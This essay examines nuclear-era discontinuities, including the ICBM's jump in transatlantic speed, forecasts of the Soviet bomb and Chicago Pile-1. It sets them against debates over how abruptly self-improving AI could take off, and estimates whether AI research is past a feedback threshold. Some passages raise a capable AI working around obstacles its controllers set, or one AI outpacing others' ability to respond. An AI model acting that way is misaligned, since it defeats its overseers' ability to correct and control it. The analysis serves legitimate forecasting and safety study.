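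The minimum of 100 years allows for uncertainty about the missile's speed, but not about the trend. The jump would be under 100 years only if the R-7 had travelled at less than 2,314 knots, and a ballistic missile that slow would come down within 300 kilometres. AI Impacts' two figures imply a linear trend of about 19 knots a year. An exponential through its records for 1919 and 1945 grows by 3.8% a year, which would put the R-7 only about 80 years ahead. The missile is a discontinuity on either trend, but whether it is a "large" one depends on which is used.

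Why did speed increase so much at once? A ballistic missile fires its engines at the start of its flight and then coasts, like a thrown ball, so its range depends on how fast it is going when the engines stop. On a flat Earth without air, the greatest possible range is

range = *v*² / *g*,

where *v* is the speed at that moment and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. Crossing the 3,000 kilometres between Newfoundland and Ireland requires about 5,400 metres per second, or 10,500 knots. The best launch angle is 45 degrees, which makes the horizontal part of this speed about 7,500 knots. Grace gets about 7,000 knots for the shortest crossing. The Earth's curvature changes these numbers somewhat, but a ballistic missile that crosses an ocean will always be far faster than an aircraft.

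Other missiles can cross an ocean slowly because their engines keep running. The American Snark, a pilotless jet, flew 4,400 miles in October 1957 and did not set a speed record.

Rockets had been faster than aircraft for years before 1957, but none could cross the Atlantic. The German A-4, better known as the V-2, flew about 320 kilometres in 1944. By the formula above, its horizontal speed was already about 2,400 knots, eight times the Constellation's. According to RussianSpaceWeb's chronology, the Soviet Union flew a copy of the A-4 in 1948, an improved missile in 1949 and the R-5, with a range of about 1,200 kilometres, in 1953. Speed grows with the square root of range, so the R-5 was about twice as fast as the A-4. A record of Atlantic crossings shows none of this progress until a rocket could fly far enough to cross, so more than a decade of progress appears in it on a single day.

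Grace points out that someone who watched both trends could have predicted the jump. We can test this roughly by extrapolating from 1953. The range of these missiles grew by about 16% a year between the A-4 and the R-5. At that rate, a missile able to cross the Atlantic would have arrived in early 1959, about a year and a half later than it did. A missile with the R-7's full range of about 8,000 kilometres would have arrived in 1965. So range also advanced faster than the trend predicted, but by eight years rather than 500.

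The same record had jumped before for the same reason. In 1919 two British airmen made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, which AI Impacts puts 351 years ahead of the trend set by ships. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but until 1919 they could not fly far enough to make the crossing. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had been able to cross the ocean at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of that trend.

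Some military leaders expected fast long-range missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* (2005) recounts that General Henry Arnold, the head of the US Army Air Forces, warned in 1943 of a weapon that would arrive too fast to hear and could destroy Washington. Yet the Air Force cancelled its long-range ballistic missile project in 1947 and put most of its effort into winged missiles. The decision had some technical justification, because atomic bombs then weighed about five tons and a missile might have landed 75 miles from its target after a flight of 5,000 miles.

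Lighter hydrogen bombs removed much of this difficulty. After the Mike test, scientists told the Air Force that a warhead of only 1,500 pounds could yield a megaton. The Air Force then cut the planned warhead of Atlas, its first intercontinental missile, from 8,000 pounds to 3,000, which reduced the missile's length from about 160 feet to 75. It also accepted misses of two to three miles instead of 1,500 feet, because such a powerful warhead did not need to land as close to its target. The hydrogen bomb and the American missile are therefore not independent cases of rapid progress.

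The missile took years to have a military effect. The R-7 entered service in January 1960, and the Soviet Union never deployed more than a few. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that one factory had made 250 missiles in a year, but in 1961 American satellite photographs showed about six intercontinental missiles in the whole country. The United States did not have as many missiles as bombers on alert until 1964.

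### The American monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949, but for most of that time it had very few. The Department of Energy lists 2 weapons for 1945, 9 for 1946, 13 for 1947, 50 for 1948 and 170 for 1949. Some other tables give higher counts. For example, Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 6, 11, 32, 110 and 235 for the same years.

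The official figures may overstate how many bombs were ready. They list nine for 1946, while AI Impacts counts four left after that year's tests, perhaps because the two counts include different things. In the spring of 1947 the United States probably had enough parts for seven bombs, but it had not fully assembled any of them. The Army Air Forces had wanted far more in September 1945, at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. According to the official figures, the stockpile passed 123 in 1949, when the US nuclear monopoly ended, and 466 in 1952.

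The United States also had difficulty delivering the bombs. According to Weapons and Warfare's *B-29 and B-36*, the B-29 and its successor, the B-50, could not reach their targets from the continental United States, so they needed bases abroad, and they were too slow to avoid jet fighters. In the summer of 1950, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Air Force sent 43 bombers to Goose Bay in Canada and stored 15 bomb assemblies in the woods a few miles from the airfield. The US nuclear monopoly was much weaker in 1946 than the word "monopoly" suggests, whether or not it was a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals).

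The Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. It ended the American monopoly in a day but had little immediate effect on the relative size of the two arsenals. CNDP's *GLOBAL NUCLEAR STOCKPILES, 1945-2009*, a table of estimates by year, lists one Soviet weapon in 1949, five in 1950 and 25 in 1951. The official American figure for 1950 is 299, about 60 times the Soviet estimate for that year. A model of the balance of power would show a sudden change in 1949 if it tracked which countries had the bomb, but a gradual change if it tracked the number of weapons.

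### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

American forecasts ranged from two years to never. Most of the forecasts in the table come from *How Long Until Armageddon?* by the historian Michael Gordin, who draws on letters, hearings and declassified files. The forecast by Irving Langmuir, a chemist who had visited the Soviet Union in 1945, comes from Time's *World War III Preview*.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Implied date |
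| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 7–10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
| Groves, to the House | October 1945 | 5–20 years | 1950–65 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15–20 years in complete secrecy, more likely 20 | 1960–65 |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | perhaps 2 years | 1947 |
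| Langmuir | about early 1946 | perhaps 3 years | 1949 |
| Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, physicists | March 1946 | about 5 years | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | at least 4 years; even 1970 would not surprise him | 1952 or later |
| CIA | July 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probably | 1953 |

Time reported that Groves had given the Senate an estimate of 20 to 60 years, but Gordin's range of 15 to 20 years comes from the record of the hearing. Both estimates were wrong by more than a decade, although nobody had better access to American atomic secrets than Groves.

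Gordin finds that people with more secret information generally gave later dates for a Soviet bomb. Groves knew how much industry a bomb required, and he knew the secret that the United States and its allies controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. According to War on the Rocks, he began consulting American industrialists in May 1945, and they told him the Soviet Union lacked the industry for such a project. The physicists paid more attention to the science, which they thought Soviet physicists could master within a few years.

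Gordin doesn't think the physicists understood the problem better than Groves. Ore shortages and damaged industry slowed the Soviet programme most, as Groves had expected. But he underestimated how far Stalin would go to overcome these obstacles. Stalin forced the economy to serve the project and took factories from occupied Europe. The physicists' forecasts were closer partly because they had given the obstacles too little weight.

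Many forecasters also didn't define what they were predicting. "Five years" might mean five years to a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. Gordin notes that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. Their agreement therefore meant less than it seemed to, and a modeller can't score such forecasts without deciding which event each person had in mind.

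The CIA's error came largely from its estimate of Soviet uranium. In early 1947 the agency learned from a source in a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole United States made three to five tons a year. According to Steury, the only plausible use for so much was making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for up to 60 tons of it a month. The analysts trusted their own estimate, based on pre-war geological surveys, over this well-placed source, and believed that the Soviet Union did not have nearly enough ore to make that much. But Soviet miners had been working deposits in the Urals since at least 1946.

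British intelligence reasoned about uranium much as the CIA did and forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951. This was closer than the CIA's forecast of mid-1953, but the two forecasts weren't independent because they shared an assumption. According to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date more than three weeks after the Soviet test, three days before President Truman announced it.

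Steury considers the American timeline a poor guide to the Soviet programme, but it was surprisingly accurate for the time between the first reactor and the first test. The first Soviet reactor started on 25 December 1946, and the first Soviet test followed about 32 months later, roughly one month more than the Americans had needed. When the CIA's analysts set January 1950 as their lower limit, they assumed the right pace but started counting from June 1947, about five months too late, which accounts for the whole error in that limit. The close match between the two intervals may be luck, since Soviet engineers had the advantage of stolen plans and the disadvantage of poor ore.

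### What espionage saved

Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 pages of material, according to a later estimate by a Soviet physicist. In September 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, was reviewing about 3,000 new pages. Ord reports that people often estimate that the spying saved the programme one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes puts it at two years, mainly because spies told the Soviet Union in March 1943 that it could use plutonium for a bomb. Without them, it might not have learned this until the Americans published an official account in August 1945.

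This estimate is hard to check because nobody can observe how the Soviet programme would have gone without its spies. A shortage of uranium may also have limited how much time the spies' information could save. Kurchatov said that uranium captured in Germany brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year. But knowing about plutonium early let Soviet scientists plan the right plants from the start, which could have saved time even while ore was short.

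If spying did save one to two years, the Soviet Union would otherwise have tested its first bomb between August 1950 and August 1951. That is close to what Szilard, Seitz and Bethe, and British intelligence predicted. According to Gordin, none of the American forecasts explicitly allowed for spying, and Groves, who knew the most about it, seems to have ignored it. So a model without espionage that predicts 1951 may be better than one that predicts 1949, since the second must contain another error that offsets this omission.

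### The gaps between the superpowers

How quickly the Soviet Union caught up depends heavily on which milestone is used, especially for the hydrogen bomb. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes a CIA history that puts the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953 "a scant nine months" after the first American one, Mike. But Ord notes that the 1953 device got most of its energy from fission. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb like Mike in November 1955.

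| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First fission bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 | Soviet Union 4 years behind |
| First test with substantial fusion | May 1951 | August 1953 | Soviet Union 2 years and 3 months behind |
| First two-stage hydrogen bomb test | November 1952 | November 1955 | Soviet Union 3 years behind |
| First successful flight of an intercontinental missile | December 1957 | August 1957 | Soviet Union 4 months ahead |
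| Intercontinental missile in service | September 1959 | January 1960 | Soviet Union 4 months behind |

The American Atlas missile flight of December 1957 covered much less than intercontinental range, and Atlas did not fly its full distance until November 1958. Measured by full-range flights, the Soviet lead was about 15 months.

The gap between the United States and the Soviet Union was clearly smaller for the missile than for the fission bomb, but this does not necessarily mean that catching up always gets easier. The two countries began their missile programmes from similar positions, because both had captured German rockets and engineers in 1945, whereas the United States had a head start of several years in fission. The time countries took to get from a first fission bomb to a first hydrogen bomb also varies too much to establish a standard pace. By Ord's dates, the United States took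 seven years, Britain five, France eight and China three.

The table compares the four episodes in each sense of "discontinuity".

| Episode | Jump in performance | Physical threshold | Shift in power | Surprise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | About 6,800 years in energy per kilogram; no clear jump per dollar | Critical mass | Created a monopoly, but with very few bombs at first | Great for the public; many physicists had six years' notice |
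| Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | None | Critical mass, as in 1945 | Ended the monopoly at once; the United States still had about 60 times as many weapons in 1950 | Great; the CIA's most probable date was nearly four years too late |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1952–54 | Less than 4 years in energy per kilogram on the post-1945 trend; 8–19 years in largest explosion | Fusion needs extremely high temperatures | An American lead of up to three years | Scientists foresaw the power in 1949 but not the date; Bravo yielded 2.5–3 times the prediction |
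| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | About 500 years in transatlantic speed on a straight line; about 80 on an exponential | None in the missile itself; its range had to exceed the width of the ocean | Small at first; about six Soviet missiles in 1961 | Great for the public; foreseeable from trends in rocket range |

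## Does the start of a chain reaction resemble self-improving AI?

A nuclear pile and an AI that improves itself both contain a feedback loop, in which the output of one round drives the next, but their thresholds are less alike. When k passes 1, the reaction in a pile goes from levelling off to growing, and anyone watching the instruments can tell within minutes. The threshold in AI research is between progress that slows down and progress that speeds up, and near it the two could look alike for years. A calculation from September 2026 puts AI research below this threshold, but using another published estimate for one of the inputs would put it above.

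### Chicago Pile-1

Fermi's pile contained about 45,000 graphite blocks and 46 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Each new layer raised k, because a smaller share of the neutrons escaped. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. His team kept k lower with wooden rods covered in cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons.

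In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) retells the events of 2 December 1942, drawing on Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb. At 10:37 a.m., with the other control rods out, Fermi had the last one pulled about halfway. The neutron count rose, then levelled off where he had predicted. He repeated this in small steps until 11:30, when an automatic safety rod dropped in and the team went to lunch. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the count would not level off. By Yudkowsky's account, the reaction then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, which is an increase of about 16,000 times.

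The count had levelled off after each earlier step because a pile with k below 1 only multiplies the few neutrons that uranium releases on its own. One initial fission leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … fissions in total, which adds up to

1 / (1 − *k*).

That is 100 fissions at a k of 0.99, 1,000 at 0.999 and about 1,700 at 0.9994. So adding uranium can raise the count substantially before the pile reaches critical mass. The reciprocal of the count shrinks towards zero as k approaches 1, so an experimenter who plots it can estimate where the threshold is before reaching it.

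### From minutes to less than a second

Above the threshold, the speed of growth depends on how quickly one generation of fissions follows another. In a graphite reactor, a typical neutron causes another fission after about a thousandth of a second. If every neutron acted that quickly, a pile with a k of 1.0006 would double its output in little more than a second, and nobody could have controlled it by moving a rod by hand.

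A small share of the neutrons arrive late and slow the reaction down. By standard textbook values for uranium-235, fragments of the split nuclei release about 0.65% of the neutrons, on average about 13 seconds after the split. Physicists call these delayed neutrons, and the rest prompt neutrons.

1. Averaged over all neutrons, the delay is 0.65% of 13 seconds, or 0.085 seconds. Adding the thousandth of a second gives an average generation of 0.086 seconds.
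2. At a k of 1.0006, each generation is 0.06% larger than the last, so doubling takes about 1,155 generations.
3. Multiplying 1,155 by 0.086 seconds gives 99 seconds.

This is approximate, because some delayed neutrons arrive much sooner than others. Treating the six standard groups of delayed neutrons separately gives a doubling time of 77 seconds. Yudkowsky's two-minute doubling time fits a k of about 1.0004 better than the 1.0006 he reports, but the difference doesn't matter for his argument.

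When k is 1.0006, prompt neutrons alone would give a k of only 0.994, so the reaction would die out without the delayed neutrons. The reaction would grow even without them if the total k were 1.0071, because prompt neutrons alone would then give a k of 1.0006.

| k | What the reaction does | Time to grow 16,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9994 | Levels off | Never |
| 1.0006 | Doubles about every 77 seconds | About 18 minutes |
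| 1.0071 | Doubles about every 0.4 seconds | About 6 seconds |

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) gives a doubling time of a tenth of a second for a pile with a prompt k of 1.0006. This implies that each neutron causes its next fission within about a ten-thousandth of a second, which is too fast for graphite. If that step takes a thousandth of a second, prompt neutrons alone would double the reaction in 1.2 seconds, and delayed neutrons shorten this to about 0.4 seconds. Yudkowsky is still right about the main point, that an increase in k of less than one percentage point makes the reaction more than a hundred times faster.

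### Yudkowsky's comparison

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how abruptly AI might advance. Yudkowsky used the pile to show that a perfectly regular cycle can produce a sudden change. If Fermi had assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56, the result could have been disastrous. Yudkowsky suggested asking the same question about a self-improving AI: how much further improvement does each improvement cause, on average?

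He called the analogy "inexact". Every fission is much like the last, but nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so an AI's growth would be far less regular.

One reader thought the story favoured Hanson, because Fermi had been right to trust a well-supported model and Hanson was the one in the debate who claimed to have such a model. Another reader answered that Fermi could check his model's precise predictions by experiment, whereas Hanson had only fitted a rough trend to a few historical events, but added that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model. Neither side could match Fermi's prediction of which withdrawal of the control rod would make the reaction self-sustaining.

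By 2013 Yudkowsky had turned the comparison into three scenarios, and added in a footnote that he intended no argument by analogy.

- **k below 1.** Each gain in performance requires far more computing power than the last. Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose returns grow with the logarithm of the work invested. A million units of work would return about 14 units, and investing those 14 as well would add almost nothing.
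- **k slightly above 1.** AI gradually takes over more of the world's intellectual work and economic growth speeds up. Yudkowsky cites a prediction by Hanson that the economy would double every month to every year. No single AI contributes more than a small part of the total.
- **Prompt k well above 1.** One AI improves itself by rewriting its software or getting more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. It becomes far more capable before others can respond.

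New chip factories are a fairly good counterpart to delayed neutrons. A factory takes years to justify the effort of building it, while a better training method may help within months. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, likewise separates the software feedback loop from others in AI development. If AI progress could sustain itself only with new factories, the pace at which people and machines could build them would limit its speed, just as delayed neutrons limited how fast the reaction in Fermi's pile could grow.

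Yudkowsky also suggests that AI might be harder to control than a pile because a capable AI, depending on its goals, might work around an obstacle, whereas uranium does not push a control rod back out.

The supplement to his later book, If Anyone Builds It, uses the pile mainly to argue that nobody understands AI nearly as well as Fermi's team understood their reactor. The team had few of the safety measures used in modern reactors, but avoided disaster because they knew where the danger lay. AI could be this poorly understood even if AI research has no sharp threshold, so this claim and the claim that AI will advance suddenly need separate evidence.

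### When AI does the research

The closest counterpart to k in AI research is r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so efficiency is proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power r.

Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of computers. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers.

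1. To double the level of software, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before.
3. AI supplies this effort twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the one before.

Each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before it if r is 1.2, and 1.35 times as long if r is 0.7. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

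| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 years | about 1,040 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years | 2 years |

These results don't match the behaviour of a pile. In a pile with a fixed k above 1, the reaction grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time, which corresponds to an r of exactly 1. With an r above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. At an r of 1.2, the model would fit infinitely many doublings into about nine years, so it must fail before then.

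The two also differ below the threshold. A pile with k below 1 stops growing, but software with r below 1 keeps improving, though more and more slowly. Fermi called a reaction "self-sustaining" if it continued to grow without help, and by that standard AI research would be self-sustaining whether r is above or below 1.

The threshold is also much less sharp for AI. Ten doublings would take 9.7 years at an r of 1.01 and 10.3 years at 0.99, a difference that could easily be lost in real data on AI progress. In the pile, a change of about a tenth of a percentage point in k separated a steady count from one that grew by a factor of thousands in half an hour. The difference was clear because about 20,000 generations of neutrons passed in that time. A difference in r would be much less clear after twenty doublings of software.

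Even the acceleration at high r depends on an assumption about time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) studies what happens if improvements come in separate steps instead of continuously. Ord calls the length of one trip around the loop the "generation time", a term he takes partly from nuclear physics. If that time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of improvements fit into any period, and AI ability can't become infinite by a fixed date, however much each step adds. For that to happen, the steps must keep getting shorter, quickly enough for infinitely many to fit before that date.

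Ord thinks the loop probably has a minimum length. Redesigning the tools around an AI model can take seconds, improving its training takes months, and replacing the most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the research, settle into a faster exponential once the loop reached that minimum, and then level off. During the exponential stage, AI progress would resemble a pile with a fixed k.

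Ord also warns against reading too much into a few measurements. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is faster than exponential, but if the growth rate kept rising by ten points a month, the quantity that is growing would never reach infinity. Without strong assumptions about how AI improves, data from a limited period can't show whether an explosion has begun. Fermi could extrapolate because he knew how neutrons behaved, but nobody has an equally reliable theory of AI research.

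### Grace's objection

Grace objects that the pile's threshold did not cause the jump of 1945. Most of the jump came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, and Grace sees no obvious equivalent of that gap in AI. The objection addresses a mistake that the pile makes easy, in which people remember that someone compared AI to nuclear weapons, which arrived abruptly, and conclude that AI will arrive abruptly too.

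Chicago Pile-1 supports her view because it shows that a device can react suddenly without the technology having improved suddenly. The pile crossed the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction in an afternoon, but it produced only about half a watt, and the first bomb test was still 31 months away.

One reply is that Yudkowsky didn't make this mistake. His argument is about feedback, and would be just as strong if nuclear bombs had been only slightly more powerful than TNT. Grace's objection therefore rules out using the 1945 jump as evidence for a sudden advance in AI, but it doesn't show that AI lacks a feedback loop.

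Even a strong feedback loop in AI might not count as a discontinuity. Suppose that software had been doubling every year, and that AI then took over improving it, with an r of 1.2. The next ten doublings would take 6.3 years, so software would be less than four years ahead of the old trend. After twenty doublings it would be almost twelve years ahead, but by AI Impacts' method, none of the many small steps along the way would be a jump of even ten years.

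Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans. They find it plausible that automated research could start "a runaway positive feedback loop", but they assume that AI will not jump far ahead when computing power and research effort increase gradually. Progress could then be very fast in calendar time without skipping any stage. The plan relies on this assumption because problems have to become visible in each generation of AI before a much more capable one arrives.

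### Is AI research already past the threshold?

Some of the data needed to answer this now exist. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would speed up if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration", and in their model it requires

(return to research) × (effect of AI ability on research effort) × (effect of software efficiency on AI ability) > 1.

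They estimate these quantities as follows.

1. The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Under steady growth this is the same as r. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.
2. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds about 6.5 points.
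3. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each additional point raises research productivity by more than 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

To estimate how much each point adds in practice, the economists compare two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%.

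The true figure is probably lower on average. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and a survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or about 2% to 4% per point. Research also needs computers for experiments, so doubling staff output does not double a laboratory's output. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing models. On the simplest assumption, making researchers four times as productive would then raise research effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point.

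But the latest points may have added much more than the first ones. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last nine of the 16 points, each of those nine added about 15%, which is right at the threshold. The economists think the effect is growing, and we can't tell from their average how large it is now.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too. It comes from an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, and other published estimates differ.

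| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold estimate comes from Epoch AI, which also publishes the index, and covers all software progress, not just the first stage of training. Using this estimate lowers the threshold to 7%, which a gain of 9% would exceed. But research effort may now be more than tripling each year, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If so, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

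Two of the economists call their estimates "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI abilities. They are least certain how much research speeds up as AI becomes more capable, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Feedback below the threshold can still greatly increase software progress. At 9% per point, the product in the economists' condition is about 0.56. If it stayed there, growth in computing power and staff would eventually produce about 2.3 times as much software progress per year as without feedback, because 1 / (1 − 0.56) is about 2.3. The same formula gives the neutron count in a pile with k below 1. A product of 0.9 would multiply progress by ten, still without self-sustaining acceleration.

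*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, another Forethought publication, also predicts very rapid progress that doesn't depend entirely on feedback. In 2025 it estimated that the computing power used in training was growing by a factor of about 4.5 a year and the efficiency of training by a factor of three, with later improvements to trained models adding another factor of three. Together these exceed a factor of 30 a year, much of it from buying more computers. If such growth continued until AI could replace human researchers, total research effort would increase enormously even if r were below 1.

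Past progress alone does not appear to have been self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for Forethought in 2025, which find that earlier software ideas do not lead to new ones fast enough to sustain progress unless AI also contributes to the research. The disagreement is about how much AI adds and how long it can keep doing so.

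A shortage of computers for experiments could hold AI back. Suppose r is 1 when researchers and computers increase together, but AI adds only researchers, who make up a third of the research effort. Each doubling of software would then take about 1.6 times as long as the last. This assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for missing computers. If they can't, progress would slow even sooner. An attempt to measure how far they can do so at AI companies was inconclusive.

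AI may also improve only some parts of its own development. If two processes each take half the computation needed to train a model, and AI almost eliminates the computation for one of them, the total falls by only about half. Progress would speed up while AI improved the easier process, then slow down once the other accounted for nearly all the computation. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", and at first it could look exactly like a lasting acceleration.

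In a direct test in 2026, METR found little sign that AI could much improve an already optimised system. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people had achieved a 33-fold speedup in 82 steps. The Decoder reports that six AI models, starting from a late record with budgets of up to $10,000, made only small contributions. But METR estimated that people needed about $2,500 of work for each 1% speedup, so $10,000 of human work would also have produced only about a 4% speedup. The test provides little evidence about less optimised systems, where improvements are easier to find.

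Even if software improvement alone is below the threshold, the wider economy could add feedback. More capable AI brings in more money, which pays for more computers and data, which in turn improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this larger loop but have not calculated whether AI meets it. That would require five more quantities, including how much AI raises economic output. Like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile, this feedback could take the total past the threshold while keeping growth relatively slow.

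Forecasters have given modest odds of a large acceleration. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware and software efficiency, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is compatible with those in the study, because an AI could do all the research even if each improvement were harder to make than the last.

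AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing more data. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the share of research budgets that companies spend on running AI researchers. They suggest a trial that measures how much productivity rises when staff switch to a more capable model. This would directly measure the gain from the newest model, which matters more for the threshold than the average gain since 2025.

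## What has nuclear history been taken to show about AI take-off?

Writers on take-off have compared a reactor with self-improving AI and have also drawn four main conclusions from nuclear history. They argue that AI may advance abruptly, that a lead of a few years could let one country dominate the rest, that AI far beyond human ability may soon follow human-level AI, and that governments may fail to recognise the decisive moment. The nuclear evidence is strongest for the last conclusion. The other three depend on features of nuclear weapons that AI may not share, such as the gap between chemical and nuclear energy or the slow manufacture of the first bombs.

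### Policy lessons and forecasts of speed

Researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons mostly want lessons for policy. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 such works and sorted them by subject: the early development of a powerful technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Typical proposals include an AI counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and controls on advanced chips like those on uranium. None of her categories concerns how fast AI will improve, partly because she left out works that made no recommendations for governing AI or reducing its risks. Her review therefore doesn't show how many people use nuclear history to forecast the speed of AI progress.

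Critics of these proposals usually object that the two technologies are too different. A nuclear weapon has one narrow use, while AI has uses across the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and people disagree about AI's dangers far more than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful without close similarity. For example, if an inspection method that works for uranium would fail for software, policymakers benefit from knowing that.

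Her defence doesn't help someone forecasting the speed of AI. Anyone who expects AI to leap forward because the bomb did needs a reason for the leap that applies to both.

### Is the bomb a counterexample to gradual progress?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects a fairly gradual take-off. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and world output was growing at about 3% when he wrote. On this view, people would see several years of very unusual growth before the most extreme changes.

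The atomic bomb looks like a counterexample to the gradual view, and Christiano largely concedes that it was abrupt. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, he says the case for a discontinuity is much stronger for the bomb than for any other technology. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, war is very sensitive to a weapon's energy per kilogram, and a weaker or less reliable bomb would not have been much cheaper. He concludes that the gradual view makes no strong prediction about nuclear weapons, so they can't refute it.

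This exception is convincing only if someone could have made it before 1945, and the evidence is mixed. H. G. Wells described atomic weapons in a 1913 novel, and physicists knew that nuclei held enormous energy. But Ord recounts that in a 1933 speech Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the idea of drawing power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and thought of a neutron chain reaction soon afterwards, perhaps the same day. Someone who believed in gradual progress could therefore have named nuclear energy in 1933 as a likely source of a sudden jump, but would have had no good way to predict whether or when it would come.

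The United States took about four years to make the first nuclear weapons, and Christiano thinks the weapons took about four more to substantially overtake conventional explosives. The wider economy was doubling about every 20 years, so the whole transition took less than half the time the economy took to double. He adds that the bomb required manufacturing on a huge scale, and that information technology can change much faster.

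He notes that nuclear power, unlike nuclear weapons, doesn't seem to have been a major discontinuity. This creates a difficulty for his test of take-off. The same source of energy changed weapons within seven years but the economy only slowly, and a graph of world output wouldn't show that countries had acquired a new kind of weapon. If AI had a similar effect, military power could shift abruptly while economic growth stayed ordinary.

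Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) returned to the dispute in a written debate that opened with Yudkowsky's comments on *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky accepted that slightly worse versions usually come before a breakthrough. He wrote that there was an almost critical nuclear pile before the first critical one, but only "one hour earlier". The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. He argued that an AI with 95% of a later system's technology need not have even 10% of its effect on the world.

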